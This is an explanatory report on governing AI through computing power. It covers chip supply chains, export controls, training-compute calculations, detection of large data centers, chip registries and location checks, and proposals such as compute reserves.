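# Compute as a Lever for AI Governance, and Its Limits

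## What does it mean to govern AI through computing power?

Compute governance means using computing power as a point of control for AI policy. Companies build and run AI systems on large numbers of specialized chips, so a government that can track those chips, or decide who gets them, can influence what companies do with AI. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and both it and the European Union subsidize chip factories. Britain, among others, funds supercomputers for researchers outside the big technology companies. Other ideas, such as an international registry of AI chips, exist only as proposals.

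People in the field shorten "computing power" to *compute*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the word to mean specialized chips plus the data centers and electricity that run them. Elsewhere it often means the amount of calculation the chips perform. A *data center* is an industrial building full of networked computers, with the power and cooling they need. An *AI chip* is a high-end data-center processor built for AI work, such as Google's TPU or a GPU from the American company NVIDIA. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, a type of chip first developed for computer graphics. Phones and gaming computers can also run some AI software, but the term "AI chip" usually excludes their processors.

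### The inputs to AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. *Training* sets these weights. Computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is a paper by nineteen researchers from universities, nonprofits and industry, several of them at OpenAI. It describes three technical inputs to a model. Data is the raw material, such as text, images and recordings. Algorithms are the methods, including the model's design and training procedure. Compute carries out the calculations. The paper also counts talent as an input, because people with the right skills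 have to combine the other three. Developers can to some extent trade one input for another. For example, a better algorithm gets the same capability out of less compute.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. Serving millions of customers takes many more, because the company has to run many copies at once. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference (running models) and R&D, which includes training. A government that watches only very large clusters may therefore notice the training of a frontier model and its mass deployment, but it would probably miss a small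 group running its own copy.

### From a chip design to a cloud account

An AI chip passes through many hands before anyone trains a model on it, and governments can intervene at most of the steps.

The path begins with a designer, most often NVIDIA, which had over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The designer decides how many calculations the chip can do each second and how quickly it can exchange data with other chips. A government can influence these choices by attaching legal consequences to them. The US export controls of October 2022 and October 2023 require a license to send certain chips to China, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls define those chips by performance thresholds. A designer that wants to keep selling there without a license has to keep its chips below the thresholds.

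The next step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the chip's circuits onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Export controls also cover these machines. Denying a country the machines limits its ability to make its own chips, and this effect lasts much longer than that of blocking its chip purchases.

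The machines are used in fabrication plants, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the plants that make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Governments have mainly intervened at this stage with subsidies, and the United States and the European Union have each provided about $50 billion to attract chip manufacturing. Governments could also count the chips the plants produce. Barnett considers this far easier than tracing chips already sold and distributed, because so few plants are involved.

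An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply this memory. TSMC then packages the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that the four leading American designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, since phones and personal computers need such wafers too. The memory and packaging are made almost exclusively for AI, so restricting either would disrupt other industries much less than restricting wafers. The United States has already restricted memory sales to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new round of export controls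 effectively closed that market.

The packaged chips go into servers, typically eight to a server in the case of NVIDIA's H100, and the servers go into data centers. At this stage a government can ask owners to report the location and computing power of their large clusters, or send inspectors. Relatively few owners hold most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

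But the owner of a chip is often not its user. Cloud companies rent out their chips over the internet, sometimes to customers on another continent. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Governments can therefore also regulate chip use through cloud companies, by requiring them to check who their customers are, much as banks do, and to report very large computing jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls give officials no means of checking who uses a chip after its sale, or of stopping a company barred from buying chips from renting equivalent capacity. It adds that US officials have proposed rules for the cloud.

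### Governing chips and measuring models

Discussions of compute governance often conflate two activities. One is deciding who may buy, own or rent AI chips, or tracking where the chips are. The other is using *training compute*, the total number of operations that went into training a model, to decide which models the law should cover.

Export controls are an example of acting on hardware. They determine who gets chips and need no information about any particular model. A US executive order of October 2023 did the other thing. It obliged companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. It did not deny anyone a chip, and a government could apply such a rule on the strength of developers' own reports. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

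Sastry and colleagues point out that the two can support each other. Someone who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it could train a model above a given threshold, and hardware records can show whether a developer has told the truth. The executive order made this kind of link by requiring reports of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. At 30% of peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

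Barnett, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a much stricter scheme that needs both parts. States would prohibit training that uses more than a set number of operations, and to enforce this they would gather all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers. Either part can fail on its own. Smuggling weakens the control of hardware because inspectors cannot monitor chips they do not know about. Once better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with fewer operations than the limit, the prohibition no longer covers it, even if inspectors can account for every chip.

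### How to calculate training compute

The unit of training compute is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can perform *per second*. People easily confuse the two quantities because their abbreviations are similar, but training compute is a total, like distance traveled, while chip speed is a rate.

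When a developer does not publish its training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds**

The peak is the speed the manufacturer lists for the chip. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically achieve 30–50% of the peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the group's database of AI models.

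Performing 10^26 operations, the figure in the executive order, in 90 days would take about 43,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. The H100 was the most typical chip for training notable models in the mid-2020s. NVIDIA lists it at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Without that shortcut, the peak is about 990 trillion, and 30% of that is 297 trillion. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 337 billion seconds, or 94 million chip-hours, which is more than 10,000 years on a single chip.

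A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so the whole cluster draws up to about 55 megawatts before cooling. If the developer achieves 50% of the chips' peak computing speed instead of 30%, 26,000 chips are enough.

In early 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. The largest companies now have much more computing power than a training run of that size needs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The run in the example would have used about 2.5% of them for three months.

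Newer chips change the result considerably. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, has a peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, again without skipping zeros. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Both chips work faster on 8-bit numbers, but less precisely. The table shows the hardware needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, assuming all chips run at 30% of their peak.

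| Chip and number format | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 43,000 | 55 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 22,000 | 28 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 10,700 | 27 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 2,450 | 6 |

The 8-bit rows are probably somewhat optimistic, since faster chips tend to spend more of their time waiting for data. But even with 16-bit numbers, the developer needs only a quarter as many of the newer chips and half the power. Switching to 8-bit numbers reduces the hardware further without changing the operation count, because Epoch AI counts operations the same way whatever the length of the numbers. The cluster an inspector would have to find can therefore shrink from 43,000 chips to a few thousand while the legal threshold stays at 10^26 operations.

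Training compute can also be estimated without knowing anything about the hardware. For most language models, it is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, because running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes just over 10^26 operations. A regulator with access to a developer's records could do both calculations and see whether they agree. Outsiders often have too little information for either. Epoch AI classes its own estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as speculative, meaning it could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

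Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is an especially effective means of governing AI because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. The same researchers, including Heim and Anderljung, raise many of the objections in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter companion piece. Better algorithms and faster chips keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so control may not last, and some dangerous models need little compute anyway. Monitoring could expose private or commercially sensitive information, and powers over large clusters could spread to ordinary computing. Licenses and reporting duties might protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Export controls may push rival countries to build their own chip industries, and may serve national advantage more than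 safety.

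## Why is compute easier to control than data, algorithms or talent?

The case for governing compute rests on two claims, both made by Sastry and colleagues: the most capable models depend heavily on compute, and governments could realistically track and withhold it. Both claims have to hold, because restricting an input achieves little if developers can do without it, and regulators cannot restrict what they cannot find.

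The first claim is based on the recent history of AI. In the 13 years to 2023, the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling roughly every six months. Cheaper computing explains only a small part of this growth. The computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, so it grew by a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over the same period. The rest came mainly from larger clusters, which companies paid for because extra compute reliably produced better models.

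Researchers have measured this relationship and call the results *scaling laws*. For a given model design and training method, a language model's error at predicting the next word falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same percentage, provided the model and its training data grow too. Scaling laws are less reliable for particular skills, which sometimes improve suddenly. More compute also helps indirectly by letting researchers test more ideas.

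Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. But Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a small number of developers will probably still build the most capable models as long as adding compute improves performance.

### Scoring the inputs

The second claim, that control is feasible, rests on four properties. Compute is *detectable*, because large clusters are hard to hide; *excludable*, meaning that people can be kept from using it; *quantifiable*; and produced by a *concentrated supply chain*. Sastry and colleagues score compute on each property against the other inputs to AI and against the trained model.

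| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are judgments rather than measurements, but most are easy to understand. Data and algorithms are information, so a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Data probably scores higher than algorithms on excludability because a large private dataset is easier to guard than an idea. Datasets also need hosting, documentation and curation, which take labor and equipment that can run short, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*.

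Nobody has a good way to quantify talent. Citation counts, for example, favor older researchers and vary between fields. Governments can influence where researchers work through visas and funding, but civil liberties rightly limit how far they can go.

Trained models have the most uneven scores because they are easy to control in some ways and hard in others. Only dozens of organizations work at the frontier, so supply is concentrated. A company can also keep a model's weights on its own servers and refuse customers it does not trust. But the weights are a file, so once someone steals or publishes them, small groups can run copies unnoticed.

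Sastry and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containing an algorithm with RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977. RSA lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, which worried agencies that read foreign communications. That summer, a National Security Agency employee warned a society of engineers that publishing such research might violate arms export law. *Scientific American* nevertheless described the method in August and offered readers the full report by mail, and a journal published it the next year. Any competent programmer could then write a working version, and officials had no way to recall the copies or detect new ones.

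A leaked chip design would be a much smaller problem, because someone who stole NVIDIA's design files would still need a plant like TSMC's to turn them into a chip.

### Finding large clusters

Compute is detectable because chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat. A large cluster therefore needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the visible signs: a very large building with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and clusters of big circular fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

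The largest sites have become much easier to see. In early 2024, AI supercomputers drew up to dozens of megawatts. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

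Outsiders can also estimate the size of these sites fairly well. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared three kinds of evidence for the server power at Colossus 2: a company filing implied at least 830 megawatts, the cooling equipment could support about 850, and the power generation could support about 900. The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

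Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, and says that smaller ones are harder to find and add up to a significant amount of compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so sites in its data in July 2026, including some still under construction, were equivalent to only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Nobody has publicly mapped the rest in the same detail, though it is not necessarily hidden. Clusters that draw less than 100 megawatts can still matter. The H100 cluster in the earlier calculation drew only about 55 megawatts before cooling, and one built from newer chips drew half as much.

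A government could also try to hide a cluster by powering it off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate. It adds that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts. The world already had an estimated 500 data centers larger than 10 megawatts in 2023, so a government could hide a cluster of that size among many ordinary ones.

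Counting chips gives an independent check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. This limits the size of any secret cluster, but the limit is high. If the missing chips were all H100s, they would be enough for more than 20 clusters of the kind in the calculation. The paper says a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but does not rule one out.

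Inspectors who have found a data center still do not know what its chips are doing. Most data centers also do work unrelated to AI, and satellite images do not show which work is which. They also do not show who is using the chips. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns. Regulators would have to ask the owner and judge whether the answer was plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. That claim would be suspicious, but a national weather service could truthfully make a similar claim about a smaller sum.

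### Possession and rental

Economists call a good *excludable* if its owner can keep other people from using it, and *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others. AI chips are both. Whoever has a chip controls its power and the network connection through which users send it instructions. Hackers may get in for a while, but the operator can shut them out after noticing them, whereas someone who has copied an algorithm keeps the copy.

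Cloud rental weakens control over compute because companies can rent chips that export controls stop them from buying. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no rule limits how much compute Chinese customers may rent, even on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Cloud companies do not publish how much these customers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its existing policies without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

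In another respect, renting out chips rather than selling them makes exclusion easier. A government that regrets a chip sale is unlikely to get the chip back, whereas a cloud company can close an account in minutes. Even OpenAI and Anthropic depend on cloud companies that could cut them off. The physical ability to exclude a customer is therefore rarely in doubt, but there may be no law requiring the cloud company to use it, or no reliable way of knowing who the customer is.

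### Counting unlike chips

Officials can generally regulate something more easily if they can measure it. An inspector can work out what a cluster is capable of from its chips' published specifications, but cannot make a similar calculation for a team of researchers.

Compute was easier to measure when nearly everyone used similar chips. Analysts now compare different types by converting them into *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

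A country's total compute, measured in H100-equivalents, can depend heavily on the number format used to compare chips. A country with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, but only 400,000 by their 16-bit speed. If a treaty capped each country's total, negotiators would have good reason to fight over the format. Memory also affects how chips compare, and Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for other uses.

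Outsiders also have incomplete records. Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between Google DeepMind and the rest of the company, so Epoch AI can only estimate that DeepMind used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google presumably knows the figure, and a regulator with the power to demand records would have much better numbers than the public does, though it would still have to agree with the company on how to count.

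### Who makes and owns the chips

Concentration strengthens the other three properties because it leaves regulators fewer companies to watch. The first three rows of the table below come from Sastry and colleagues, and the row on ownership comes from Epoch AI. The last row comes from Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, and covers all cloud computing, not just AI.

| Stage | Leading companies | Share | Date of figure |
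|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 2024 |
| Contract manufacturing of advanced chips (10 nanometers and below) | TSMC | about 90% | 2020 |
| Design of data-center GPUs | NVIDIA | over 90% | 2021–2023 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | end of 2025 |
| Cloud infrastructure services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 67% | mid-2026 |

NVIDIA's share covers only GPUs, so it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which have become a large part of the market. Google owns about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three-quarters of that comes from its own TPUs, which therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google,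 shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies and that Anthropic alone wants at least a million. Amazon has its own line of chips, called Trainium. OpenAI has one too, which Broadcom started shipping in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

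NVIDIA is still the largest supplier of AI chips, but it is receiving a smaller share of its biggest customers' capital spending. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that the company received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Some of this decline may reflect higher spending on land and buildings. Still, a government that hoped to control AI chips by regulating one American designer would now have to regulate several.

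But the leading American designers all draw on the same limited manufacturing capacity, which Epoch AI tracks. A company that switches from NVIDIA's chips to TPUs is therefore still subject to a control applied at TSMC, where AI chips now bring in about a third of revenue (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). Huawei is the main exception, but its output remains far below NVIDIA's. The table's figure for TSMC is several years old, so TSMC's exact share today may well be different.

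Ownership has meanwhile become more concentrated. The five companies in the table held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024, eight percentage points less than at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at that point, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates, and this share has been falling. (The estimate does not include smuggled chips.)

The use of AI compute is more dispersed than its ownership. Epoch AI finds that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller cloud customers and to tasks such as choosing which ads and posts to show people. A rule for chip owners would therefore affect many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier models, unless it made exceptions.

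### What physics guarantees and what it does not

Some of compute's advantages come from chips being physical objects, and would survive any change in the market. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and no improvement in technology will let people copy it the way they copy a file. It can perform only so many operations per second, it needs electricity, and its holder can unplug it.

Compute is governable partly because AI chips are physical, but also because so few companies can make them. Bicycles are physical too, and easy to count and lock up, but no government could decide who in the world may have one, because too many workshops can make them. The small number of chipmakers is a feature of today's industry that will probably change slowly. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a new competitor would face similar obstacles. Chip design has changed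 much faster, as Google's TPUs show.

The size of the largest sites also depends partly on current technology. Every cluster must use some power, but the amount per operation keeps falling. Developers put their chips close together because communication over long distances is slow and costly. If they learned to train frontier models efficiently across many small sites, each site would be much harder to notice, even though the total number of chips might stay the same. Counting chips at the factory would still work, but satellite images would be much less useful.

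### When research labor runs on chips

Talent is the hardest input to AI to measure, and free societies have good reasons not to control it closely. But research labor becomes easier to measure and control as AI systems take it over. An automated researcher is a trained model running on chips, so its work has most of the properties that make compute governable. It happens in data centers, the owner of the chips can stop it, and an inspector could measure it in chip-hours.

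Today, a government that blocks chip sales to a rival country leaves that country's scientists free to look for methods that need fewer chips. If AI did most of the research there, the same restriction would also shrink the research workforce. Conversely, a company with many chips but few good researchers could then use its chips to make up for the shortage.

Compute already limits what human researchers can do, since they need it to test their ideas. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Automated researchers would need chips both to run and to conduct experiments, so a company under a strict compute cap would have to divide its chips between generating ideas and testing them.

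The more chips each automated researcher needs, the more a cap on compute would limit labor. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. If it takes 40 H100s, and OpenAI used about 85,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of its 2025 research compute, to run such copies, it would have about 2,100 of them working day and night, each able to handle many tasks at once. Halving the company's compute would remove about a thousand. But a group with only 1,000 chips, which would be very hard to find, could still run 25 copies, and these might be as productive as a sizable human team.

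Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure of research labor, because they measure how long the automated researchers work but not the quality of their ideas. If a company switched to a better model, its research capacity could rise sharply while an inspector counted the same number of chips.

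## What can a government do once it can see and control compute?

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses of compute governance into three functions. *Visibility* means finding out who is building and running advanced AI, for example by counting the chips in a data center. *Allocation* means influencing who gets compute, how much, and for what, as when a government gives chip time to medical researchers. *Enforcement* means preventing or punishing violations of the rules, which could include ordering a cloud company to cut off a customer. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable, and they offer them as options rather than recommendations.

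Governments already use some of these measures, while others need chips that nobody has built. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a product or working prototype. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear way to build them. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and they do not cover most forms of allocation. For those, the table gives their status in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

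| Function | Mechanism | Who would run it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimates from public data | Governments, outside researchers | Currently deployable, but rough |
| Visibility | Reports on large computing jobs | Cloud companies and developers | Usage records deployable, identity checks near-term |
| Visibility | Chip registry | Chipmakers and resellers, with outside auditors | Near-term |
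| Visibility | Chip location checks | Chipmakers and export authorities | Near-term |
| Visibility | Workload checks that reveal only compliance | Inspectors | Requires R&D |
| Allocation | Public compute | Science agencies | In use |
| Allocation | Priority for defensive uses | Governments | Mostly proposed |
| Allocation | Production quota or compute reserve | One or more governments | Proposed |
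| Allocation | Joint international project | Member states | Proposed |
| Enforcement | Export license conditions | Export authorities | In use |
| Enforcement | Conditional cloud access | Cloud companies, under a regulator's rules | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Digital licenses inside chips | Chipmakers and regulators | Requires R&D |
| Enforcement | Built-in limits on linking chips | Chipmakers | Speculative |
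| Enforcement | Shared authority over training runs | Several governments or auditors | Speculative |

A government regulating its own companies can do a lot with the mechanisms that are ready. Rival countries checking each other's compliance with a treaty would need more, because neither could rely on records kept by the other's companies. The mechanisms that would help them most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

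### Visibility

A government can begin with public information, such as satellite images and company filings, which requires no new legal powers. It can combine these data with scaling laws to roughly forecast what each developer could train in a year or two. The danger is that governments will trust such estimates too much. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for the United States to build more of its own, and an inflated estimate of a rival's computing power could create similar pressure. Electricity data are particularly easy to misread, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

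Reports from cloud companies are more precise. Each company checks who the customer is, who owns the customer's business and what the chips are for. It then counts the chip-hours, as it already does for billing, and alerts the regulator when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. None of this requires reading the customer's code or data. Classifiers can also help identify what kind of work the chips are doing from power consumption, network traffic and processor activity. They have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

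Cloud reports do not cover companies that run their own chips, so developers have to report too. Both the EU's AI Act and the revoked US executive order relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A careless reporting system could also do harm. The regulator's files would describe every leading developer's plans, making them an obvious target for spies, and an official who left to work for one developer would know its competitors' secrets.

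A chip registry would show who owns the hardware. The factory would give each chip a unique identity, and every seller and reseller would record its transfer. Auditors would then compare the chips in a data center with the registry. If a chip were missing, they could trace it to its last registered owner, whom the law could hold responsible. Engineers still need a cheap way to give each chip an identity that nobody can alter. One candidate identifies chips by tiny differences in how they were manufactured. A registry that included small owners would be far more intrusive than one limited to large operators, and a corrupt government could misuse either.

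Between audits, a chip could help confirm its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler could delay the reply, but this would only make the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

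The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which could require such checks on exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism, such as a location check or a periodic audit. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that owners could prepare for audits held on a regular schedule, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice.

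The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an interview that NVIDIA's staff had privately agreed they could do the tracking, as relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. That makes the association's claim of infeasibility hard to accept, though it shows little about how reliably the method would work on millions of chips. In November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defense legislation.

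A government can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. The most ambitious form of visibility would establish a single fact, such as whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit, and disclose nothing else. In one design, the chips regularly record a *hash* of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change at all. The developer later gives this record to inspectors, who choose parts of the training run, repeat them on a cluster that both sides trust, and check that the hashes match. If they do, the inspectors report only that the developer complied.

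This would require chips whose records the owner cannot forge and an efficient way to prove that the records are complete. Nobody has either yet at the scale of a frontier training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster instead, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The method does not address clusters that a country never declared. Inspectors would also need to see enough to catch a developer cheating without learning trade or military secrets. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem, and engineers designed devices that confirm certain properties of a warhead without revealing its design.

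### Allocation

Governments already buy compute for people who cannot afford it. A science agency builds or rents a cluster, invites proposals, and gives the successful applicants free chip time. The US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers broadly follow this model. Some supporters also see it as a counterweight to the largest AI companies. The chips are of little use without people who know how to run large AI projects, and a poorly supervised program could fund dangerous research. Many economists would also rather give recipients money than a particular good such as compute.

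A government can also favor certain kinds of work. Sastry and colleagues draw on the idea of *differential technological development*, which means developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. For example, a government could lend a large cluster to a project that finds and repairs security flaws in widely used software. The project could repair the software before cheaper computing lets small groups build tools to attack it, which matters because no regulator can watch every small cluster. But officials would have to judge in advance which projects are protective, and a program that finds flaws to repair them could also help an attacker.

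A government can also use access to chips as an incentive for other countries. The US AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, capped chip imports for most countries. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the caps could rise if providers met security standards and accepted strict reporting, or if the country reached an agreement with the United States. A government could also use its influence over compute to reserve part of the world's cloud capacity for poorer countries at a subsidized price.

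Changing the overall pace of AI is a much larger step. Subsidies for chip factories probably already speed it up. To slow it down, a government could limit how many AI chips companies may produce each year. This would raise prices, especially hurting users who can barely afford compute now. It would also discourage investment in factories, and because new ones take years to build, production might not recover quickly if the government later lifted the limit. Such a limit also gives officials little say in who gets the chips.

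Sastry and colleagues describe a *compute reserve* as an alternative. One or more governments would buy most or all of the newest chips at market prices, then decide how quickly to resell them or rent them out. Every six months, for example, the operators would review whether safety measures were keeping up with AI. If not, they might fill only half of each order and hold back the rest, perhaps renting those chips out for graphics work. Suppose 20 million chips were in use and companies ordered 6 million more. Filling half the order would bring the total to 23 million instead of 26 million. AI development would have less new compute, but it would continue, and better algorithms would still help it.

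The paper compares the reserve to central banks and to governments' emergency oil stockpiles. But unlike oil, stored chips quickly become less useful as newer ones come out. The reserve would also need a lot of money up front, and it would give its operators a degree of power over an entire field of technology that societies rarely entrust to officials.

Several governments could instead build frontier AI together, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Member countries would pay for a large shared cluster and increase their contributions in small steps, each waiting for the others to do the same. The more a country contributed, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of similar size. Members could pause the work if they had safety concerns, and could share a finished model through an online service. Nobody has settled who would govern such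 a project or how it could satisfy all its members. At worst, an oppressive government could gain control of the only organization building the most capable AI.

### Enforcement

Export licenses let a government attach conditions to a sale. Since January 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell NVIDIA's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case. It had previously presumed it would deny them. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a *total processing performance* (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H200, like the H100, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip has a TPP of at least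 64,000, well above the limit.

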